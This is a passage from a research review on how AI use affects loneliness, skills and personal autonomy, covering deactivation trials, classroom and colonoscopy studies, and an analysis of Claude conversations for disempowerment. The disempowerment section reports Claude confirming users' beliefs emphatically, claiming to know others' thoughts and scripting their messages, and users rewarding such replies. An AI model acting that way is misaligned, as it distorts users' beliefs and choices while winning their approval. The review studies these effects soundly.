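Attrition also makes it misleading to compare the two surveys' averages. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who were less satisfied to begin with. The difference does not by itself show a decline during a year of chatbot use.

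About half the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year when they enrolled, so the study missed anyone who had tried it, felt worse and quit before enrolment.

### Two weeks without AI

A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop, which avoids much of the uncertainty about cause. The design comes from social media research, in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Zhao and colleagues summarise that work as showing that people who abstain can socialise more offline and feel better. Zhao explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that many earlier experiments had introduced people to AI, but that assistants had become so common that the effects of sustained use mattered more.

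Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. Most used ChatGPT for practical purposes. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the experiment mainly tests whether a work tool displaces human contact.

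Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, including phones. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report this themselves. Of the people who finished the study, 92 percent of those assigned to avoid AI for one day complied fully, compared with 81 percent of those assigned to avoid it for two weeks. Everyone completed longer surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, and eleven short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact.

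The next table gives the change in the two-week group minus the change in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
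| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The gaps in time spent socialising and in the number of people participants met grew significantly from day to day. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53 times in 100. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.30. Their registered analysis compared the first and last surveys, but they replaced it with one that used all the surveys. A version of the registered analysis gave estimates of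 similar size.

Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was −0.16. The interval around that figure, about −0.30 to −0.03, includes the earlier estimate, so the effect may not have grown. People in the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than people in the one-day group, which they had not at the end of the break. The groups still did not differ in emotional state or general wellbeing.

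Stopping reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, by about 0.11 for each additional standard deviation of account age. Reported minutes of use per day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may gradually become part of people's routines, so its effects depend on how long they have used it. But they did not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ in their jobs or social lives and might have benefited more from any break.

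### Why the control group stopped for a day

Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to take a one-day break from AI, so that everyone in the study agreed to give up AI, installed the same software and expected a bonus. If the control group had carried on as normal, its members would have known that they were the comparison group, and people in the other group could have guessed more easily what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers also hoped that similar experiences would keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

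That second aim failed, because 14 percent of the two-week group left before the last survey, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group. The bonus for complying probably explains part of this difference, since it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. The experiment understates the benefit of stopping if the people who left the one-day group were lonelier than those who stayed, and overstates it if they were less lonely. Weighting the results to account for dropout gave similar estimates, but weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

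The one-day break also means the experiment compares fourteen days without AI with one day without it, followed by ordinary use. If one day away changes how people use AI afterwards, the full effect of stopping is larger than the reported effect.

### From a helpful break to a harmful habit

In the notation used earlier, the experiment estimates Y(14 days off) − Y(1 day off) for current users. The harm of using AI would be Y(AI) − Y(never started), which the experiment can't estimate because every participant had already started using AI. So if giving up AI made people less lonely, it doesn't follow that using it had made them lonelier.

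The social differences between the groups widened during the two weeks. If they came only from the novelty of interrupting a habit, which may lead people to think about how they spend their time, they should have shrunk as the novelty wore off. A large French experiment is a better test of this explanation, because it added AI to people's routines instead of removing it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those with the extra conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. If disrupting a routine were enough to reduce loneliness, they should have become less lonely too.

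The two experiments changed different things, however. Zhao and colleagues mostly took away practical help from AI, while the French researchers added personal conversation with it. Fréget told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, that talking to an AI might sometimes prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out. That mechanism differs from no longer asking a colleague for help. The French effects may also be very small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, planned for a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, and the final sample was 12,365 people. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly better emotional wellbeing in people assigned to chatbots than in people without one, though uneven dropout makes that comparison unreliable.

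The payment is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People who stayed off AI for two weeks earned about $74 more than the control group, which could have paid for a few evenings out. But the extra money did not detectably improve their mood. Researchers could settle this by paying the control group the same amount to give up something unrelated, such as online shopping, for two weeks.

Participants also knew what they were giving up, and many will have heard that technology isolates people. Someone who expects a break from AI to help their social life may arrange to see friends, or may just remember the two weeks as more sociable. The one-day control reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. If people had reported that everything was better, their general wellbeing should have risen too, and it didn't. But expecting less loneliness in particular would produce the results that Zhao and colleagues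 found, and would also fit the French results.

The persistence of the effect is also hard to explain if AI makes people lonely by displacing human contact, because loneliness should then return when they start using it again. The two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did at the follow-up, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, usage did not differ significantly between groups. Perhaps people had renewed friendships that lasted, changed how they used AI in ways that minutes and messages don't measure, or come to believe that the break was good for them.

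Finally, the results apply only to people who would stop using AI for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users and invited 1,250. Anyone who depends on AI for their income, or who would find two weeks without it distressing, probably set a higher price. These people might gain more from stopping, or lose their main source of support.

The main result still stands. Two weeks without AI made willing users slightly less lonely, and participants' written accounts make it credible that this was partly because AI had been displacing human contact. Nearly 19 percent of the answers from the two-week group described seeking more interaction with others, and 7.7 percent described asking people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. About 42 percent reported little or no change in their social interactions.

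Along with the benefit, the two-week group may have had a drop in productivity that the researchers did not detect. The group worked as many hours as the control group, but may have got less done per hour without their usual tools. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that encourage people to work together, rather than giving up AI altogether.

### Where the surveys and the experiments differ

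The year-long surveys and the two-week withdrawal both point towards slightly more loneliness or slightly less contact, on average, with greater AI use. Heavy use in the ChatGPT trial was linked to the same pattern. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey and the two-week break may have been more sensitive to feelings of isolation than a general wellbeing scale, which may explain why a trial that measured only broad health could find no effect.

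Zhang and colleagues found lower general wellbeing among intensive users of Character.AI, while Zhao and colleagues found no change in wellbeing when people stopped using AI. The questionnaires may explain part of this disagreement. Three of the six statements that Zhang and colleagues used concern loneliness, belonging and support, so their result could largely reflect social wellbeing. Two weeks may also be too short for more time with other people to improve someone's satisfaction with life.

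The evidence on who is most affected is also inconsistent. Among Character.AI users, more intensive chatbot use was associated with less human contact, but having used chatbots for longer was not. In the deactivation experiment, the effect varied with account age but not with daily minutes of use. These findings could both be right, because the Character.AI measure of intensity included emotional attachment as well as time, and a companion may displace contact in a different way from a work assistant. Neither is strong enough for a developer to use in deciding which users to worry about.

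The evidence about companion users comes from surveys, so the obvious next step would be a deactivation experiment with them. It would need more care than one with people who use ChatGPT for work, because some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. Two weeks without the companion could measure the pain of losing it more than the effect of using it. Researchers could instead limit use to a fixed time each day and record whom participants see.

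Some uses of AI may increase human contact. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them used an AI to prepare for it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those people were more likely to have the conversation. An experiment in which people stop using AI entirely would also stop this use, so it could only measure the net effect of uses that replace contact and uses that lead to it.

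Whether AI replaces human contact also depends on how much other people use it. When one person gives up AI for two weeks, their colleagues still have it and may answer a question by suggesting ChatGPT. If a whole office stopped, people might turn to each other more than the experiment suggests. Displacement also affects the person who would have been asked for help. Ruo-Ning Li, whose student trial found that texting a stranger reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did, told the University of British Columbia's news service that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. Researchers could test both effects by assigning whole teams or households to a break from AI and surveying all their members, including those who had never used it.

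## Skills tested after the AI is taken away

Researchers who study skills let people practise a task with AI, then take the AI away and compare their test scores with those of people who practised without it. This largely avoids a problem with asking people who gave up AI for two weeks how lonely they felt. Those people knew what they were giving up, and their expectations may have affected their answers. A test can also reveal a loss that the person hasn't noticed.

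Skills have to be tested after the AI is taken away, because people's scores with help overstate what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. The strongest evidence therefore comes from trials that randomly assign the help.

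### Learning less and losing a skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates the use of an existing skill from the formation of a new one. A doctor who can do less unaided after a period of AI use than before it has lost a skill, which is often called deskilling. A student may be able to do more unaided after using AI than before, but less than if they had practised with a textbook instead.

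Researchers need to know how well people performed before using the AI to show that they lost a skill, but can show that people learned less by comparing randomly assigned groups at the end. The trials with school students and programmers described next are about learning, and the colonoscopy study is about losing a skill.

### Mathematics with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised problems and then sat an exam without notes or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted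 towards students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only its textbook and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a GPT-4 tutor with guardrails. The tutor's hidden prompt contained the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, along with an instruction to give hints without revealing the full answer.

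The next table adds the estimated effects to the average score of the group without AI, out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor with guardrails | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The 17 percent is a relative drop, equal to 5.4 points out of 100, or an effect size of about 0.2.

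Bastani and colleagues think that students relied on the chatbot for answers instead of working through the problems. Students' most common message asked for the answer, and when the researchers repeatedly sent the same request, GPT-4 answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. The researchers found no clear sign that students did worse on exam problems matching those where the chatbot had reasoned badly, as they should have if its reasoning had misled them. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered students' marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although the arithmetic errors should have been easier to spot. Both results suggest that students were copying its answers. There was weak evidence that the arithmetic errors also lowered exam marks, so the wrong answers may have done some harm too.

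Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better when they had not. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the chatbot's harm and wrongly shown a benefit from the tutor.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show how much students remembered later. It can show that students with the ordinary chatbot gained less from the session than they would have from their books, but not that anyone became worse at mathematics.

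### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

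In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the control group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. In the next, about 25 percent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online studies without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI use because some people in their control groups also use AI.

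In the main trial, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). It finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Shen and Tamkin call the gap in quiz scores 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Either way, the effect is much larger than in the mathematics trial, where "17 percent" was a relative fall, equal to about 5 percentage points. With only 26 people in each group, the effect size (d) could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 1.3.

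The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing errors is practice at finding faults.

The researchers also grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant. The groups that left the coding or debugging to it, twelve people in all, averaged 24 to 39 percent on the quiz. The groups that asked about concepts or wanted the code explained, also twelve people in all, averaged 65 to 86 percent, about as well as people without AI. But the 86 percent is the average of two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with, or more interested in Trio.

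Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn the library. A programmer who expects to use it for years might work differently. The quiz also came right after the task, so it's unknown whether the gap would last or close with a few more days of practice.

### Trials that find gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and others could use none. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, an effect size of 0.27.

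Cheating was more common in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that it could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. The result a week later is more persuasive, especially because 97 percent of the students came back.

Students with AI may have gained because they spent more of their time reading and searching, and less of it writing, than the others. Both groups spent the same total time on the task. The test covered facts and concepts, so reading was good preparation. In the mathematics trial, by contrast, the exam required students to solve problems, and the chatbot could solve the practice problems for them.

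Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies to a fixed amount of study time. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner. They cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks and lowered exam marks. The losses were concentrated among students who earned high homework marks unusually quickly, probably by having AI do the work.

Other trials have found losses. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After using AI, people performed worse alone and were more likely to give up. According to Fan, the harm was mostly to those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan also describes a trial by Barcaui with a much longer delay. Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11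 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

On average, the randomised evidence favours AI. Contractor and Reyes pooled 13 experiments and found a mean gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many of these experiments tested AI with teacher guidance or special instructions, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of using an ordinary chatbot at home. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

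Most evidence covering months or years is observational. Fan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, students on one large learning platform spent less time on problems that AI could answer, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a shift between cohorts of competitive programmers towards a style of practice consistent with AI help, but does not attribute the shift to AI. Fan proposes linking people's chat records, with their consent, to later tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

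### The tutor as a tested remedy

Researchers tested the tutor in the mathematics trial by measuring students' own later performance, whereas many other safety fixes are tested only on a model's replies. The tutor prevented the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. Students who used it scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than the group without AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2.9 to +2.1. The tutor therefore probably did not cause a loss as large as the 5.4 points estimated for the ordinary chatbot.

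Students with the tutor scored more than twice as well in practice as those with books alone, but the tutor did not improve their exam scores. Practice scores alone would therefore have overstated its benefit. AI also helped the weakest students most during practice, which narrowed the gap between students, but the gap was no narrower in the exam.

It's unclear which feature of the tutor protected students' skills. It withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions, so it rarely made mistakes. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. A trial could separate the two effects by adding a chatbot that has the correct solutions and gives them on request.

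The protection also depended on the classroom setting. Teachers wrote out solutions and likely mistakes for each problem, and staff made sure students opened no other websites. At home, a student who is tired of hints can switch to a chatbot that gives the answer. Anthropic points to the learning modes now available in Claude Code and ChatGPT, but it did not test them in its trial, and users can turn them off.

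Some forms of AI help improve people's skills as well as preventing their loss. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They did the work that the test would later require themselves, and improved by almost a full standard deviation. However, giving less help is not always better. In another trial that Fan describes, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on them, and were less likely to revise their work than students who received direct advice.

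### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied a skill that people already had. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination.

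The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

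No group of doctors went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. After Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer growths. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could have shown whether they rushed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

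The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, doctors using AI should have found adenomas in more than 28.4 percent of examinations, but they found them in 25.3 percent. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. The researchers suggest another explanation, that doctors in the earlier trials had already come to depend on AI, which made their unaided work look worse and the AI look more useful than it was.

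Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention because they were used to a machine pointing things out. A week without AI might restore their old habits, but nobody tested them after such a break. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

### When a lost skill is a harm

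Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly, because a calculator is always at hand. Someone could say the same about losing skill with a programming library, or even at colonoscopy, if the AI never has to be switched off.

How far this argument holds depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that doctors' unaided detection rate falls by L points after AI arrives, and that AI adds G points whenever it is on. If it is on for a share p of examinations, detection improves overall only when

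pG > L, or p > L/G.

AI would have to be on for at least 74 percent of examinations to make up for the 6.0-point fall in the Polish study, assuming the 8.1-point gain from the earlier trials. With the 2.9-point gain in the Polish study itself, even permanent use would not make up for the fall. Both calculations assume that AI caused the whole fall, which is doubtful, but they show that patients can be worse off even when a tool is always available.

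People may also need a skill to check the tool's work. Bastani and colleagues make this argument about GPT-4, whose errors students failed to catch. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which weakens the argument there, but it still applies to work where errors are rare but serious. Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz around checking, so it left out questions about writing code and tested whether people could read code and find faults in it. But a programmer at work can also ask an AI to look for faults. To find out whether people with weaker knowledge miss more errors, researchers would have to give both groups flawed code and an AI assistant, then count the errors each group misses.

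It also matters whether people know what they are giving up. The programmers who used AI reported learning less than the others did, and some said they wished they had paid more attention. Someone who knowingly relies on the assistant instead of learning a programming library has chosen to give up that skill, and a later section considers the view that losing skills in this way need not disempower anyone. The students with the ordinary chatbot believed they had learned as much as everyone else, so they did not knowingly choose to learn less.

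## Signs of harm in real conversations

The students who practised with an ordinary chatbot learned less without noticing, and only an exam revealed the loss. Outside a trial there is no such exam, but there is a record of the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for signs that the AI could distort what people believed, valued or did. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which holds the data.

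### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't depend on how much power someone has in general, so a prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values counts as empowered in this sense.

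The main example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort their beliefs by leading them to think the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know the facts, but pressure they don't notice might distort their value judgment, so that they come to hold that economic needs should override protecting nature. Someone who understands and values the forest might also be short of time and have the AI write a public comment for them. If the comment misstates their position, their action no longer fits their values. The same harms could also favor protecting the site, for example if the AI persuaded someone that worthless scrubland was a precious forest.

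This definition leaves out most lost skills. According to Sharma and colleagues, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. A lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. A programmer who knowingly relies on an assistant instead of learning a library would therefore not be disempowered either. The students are a harder case because they were wrong about how much they had learned.

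A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not they did. They compared this to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about their illness. This creates potential for disempowerment, but the patient isn't actually disempowered if the doctor serves their interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having sent a message the AI wrote.

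### How an AI graded the conversations

To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000, or 7 percent, remained. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales and wrote summaries of the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

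Three of the scales measure disempowerment potential. The other four measure "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. The severe rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Scale | What a severe rating means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
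| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
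| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild ratings for the three kinds of potential were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though a chart in Anthropic's summary puts this nearer 9.5 percent. These figures include moderate ratings, so they aren't comparable with the 1 in 1,300 for severe reality distortion. The paper's counts imply that between 0.9 and 1.9 percent of all conversations had moderate or severe potential, depending on how much the three kinds overlap. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were therefore roughly four to nine times as likely to have it as the average conversation.

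The AI distorted reality mainly by agreeing emphatically with something the user already believed, or by claiming to know what another person was thinking. It seldom did so by inventing facts. In one group of conversations about romance, it wrote messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users nearly always asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back.

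In the main check on the grader, a person rated only 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74 percent of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96 percent, which leaves 13 ratings that differed by two levels or more. That is reasonable agreement for a subjective judgment, but the sample is too small to establish how often a rare rating occurs. Opus rated reality distortion potential as severe in about 1,140 conversations, or 1 percent of those that passed the first screen. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in every hundred harmless conversations it graded, those errors alone would explain almost the whole count, and the check can't rule out that error rate.

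There were errors in the other direction too. In a separate test, the first screen discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated as having moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Disempowerment potential became more common as each amplifying factor became more severe, but the same model rated both from the same text. A user who writes that they trust only the AI's moral guidance could score highly both for leaving value judgments to it and for treating it as an authority, so part of the association may come from overlapping definitions.

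Outside researchers have had similar difficulties. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups used its analysis tool to investigate their own questions, each using about 250,000 conversations. The results depended on how they worded the questions, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

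### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues convert their rates into numbers for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. This assumes that people use the other chatbot for the same things as Claude, and that it responds in the same way. Around 40 percent of the Claude conversations involved software development, so the numbers could be very different for a companion app.

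Even exact rates would not show how many people were affected. Over 30 days, 76,000 conversations a day add up to about 2.3 million. These could come from 2.3 million people who each had one such conversation, or from 76,000 people who had one every day. The second case would worry researchers of long-term harm much more.

The rates also don't measure how many people came to harm. Someone who already believed their neighbours were spying on them might have found the same agreement on an internet forum as they got from the AI. The 300,000 conversations with severely vulnerable users would include any in which the AI helped, for example by persuading someone in crisis to call a friend.

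The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent, or about 720 and 270 conversations in their sample. They regard these figures as lower limits, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to tell it. That is plausible, but treating the figures as lower limits also assumes that the grader raised few false alarms, and the researchers had only a handful of examples to check this part of the grading with.

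The more serious omission is the user's history. The grader saw one conversation at a time, but a severe rating for value judgments or actions depends on a pattern of repeated delegation. Someone who asks what to say to their partner forty times in one long conversation could receive a severe rating. Someone who asks once an evening for forty evenings, in a new conversation each time, could receive forty mild ratings, although their habit has lasted longer and may be harder to break. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the same problem with ten messages about low mood.

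### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers used the same grader and instructions for every month, so a change of method can't explain the increase.

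The share rose over several months instead of jumping when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out, which counts against the idea that the new models caused the rise by responding differently from earlier ones. People also began to rate more conversations about personal subjects, but the share rose within those subjects too, so this can't fully explain the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

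Better models could also have changed the sample. If Claude makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer people will press thumbs down to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The share of positive ratings did rise, from 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later. But fewer complaints alone would have increased the share of all other conversations by only about a tenth, too little to explain a sharp rise. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude became more disempowering.

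### Why approval is a poor guide

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. The same pattern appeared within each subject, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding help. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

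Users gave ratings well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. The grader identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it, so the low ratings are less informative than they seem. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. Most of them showed no sign of doubting those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

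Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. If people prefer disempowering replies, this training could make such replies more common. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an AI into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Its choices made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

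The difference between a disempowering reply and an acceptable one can be small. In one example, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both replies advise keeping the television off. The grader marked one as disempowering because it gave direct instructions, and accepted the other, which added that the parent knew the child best. Adding this may show respect for the parent's authority, but nobody has shown that it changes what parents do or how confident they become.

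### Values that the system may have changed

The beliefs covered by the definition can be checked against facts, such as whether a forest contains endangered species. Value judgments can be checked only against the person's own values, which months of conversation may change. Suppose someone who believes couples should talk things through starts asking an AI about their troubled relationship. A year later, they believe people should protect themselves first, have left their partner and are grateful for the advice, though their earlier self might have been appalled.

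Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their question is what an AI should aim for when its own actions can change what a person wants, but the same options are available to someone judging harm afterwards. Write V(t, s) for the value of what happens at step t according to the person as they are at time s. Over a series of steps, we could add up

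- V(t, start), which judges everything by the person's earlier values;
- V(t, t), which judges each step by the values they hold at that step; or
- V(t, end), which judges everything by their later values.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and would value seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who values them at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, then showing him the theories for H steps scores

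−100 + 100(H − 1)

by the values he holds at each step. After three steps the total is +100, so an AI that aims to satisfy Bob at every moment should convert him. By his later values, even the first step scores +100, so the case for converting him is stronger still. Only his earlier values count against it.

That seems to favour judging the AI by the user's earlier values, but this standard gives bad results in other cases. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he first uses the AI, an AI that follows his earlier values would have to keep him believing in them, even if he later begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

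We can't tell from the numbers which values should count. If Bob dreads exercise and an AI coaxes him into a routine he comes to love, the values could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet most people would approve of this change. Carroll and colleagues compare five further standards, none of which works in every case.

| Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Use the values the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping someone improve on those values |
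| Satisfy present values, but never alter how they would have developed | Often permits the AI only to do nothing |
| Consider only the immediate step | Can favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Choose one set of values as correct | Somebody has to decide which set |
| Require that the AI is at least as good as no AI by every set of values the person could come to hold | Often permits the AI only to do nothing |

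They conclude that there may be no definitive answer, even for an AI that knew exactly what people wanted at every moment. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without solving this problem.

The harm researchers find in conversations depends on the standard they use to judge it. A thumbs up reflects the user's values at the time, while regret reflects the values they hold later. If an AI has changed someone's values thoroughly, that person will feel no regret, so researchers could count fewer regrets as the AI's influence grows. Regret can also overstate harm, since people sometimes regret decisions that were right for them.

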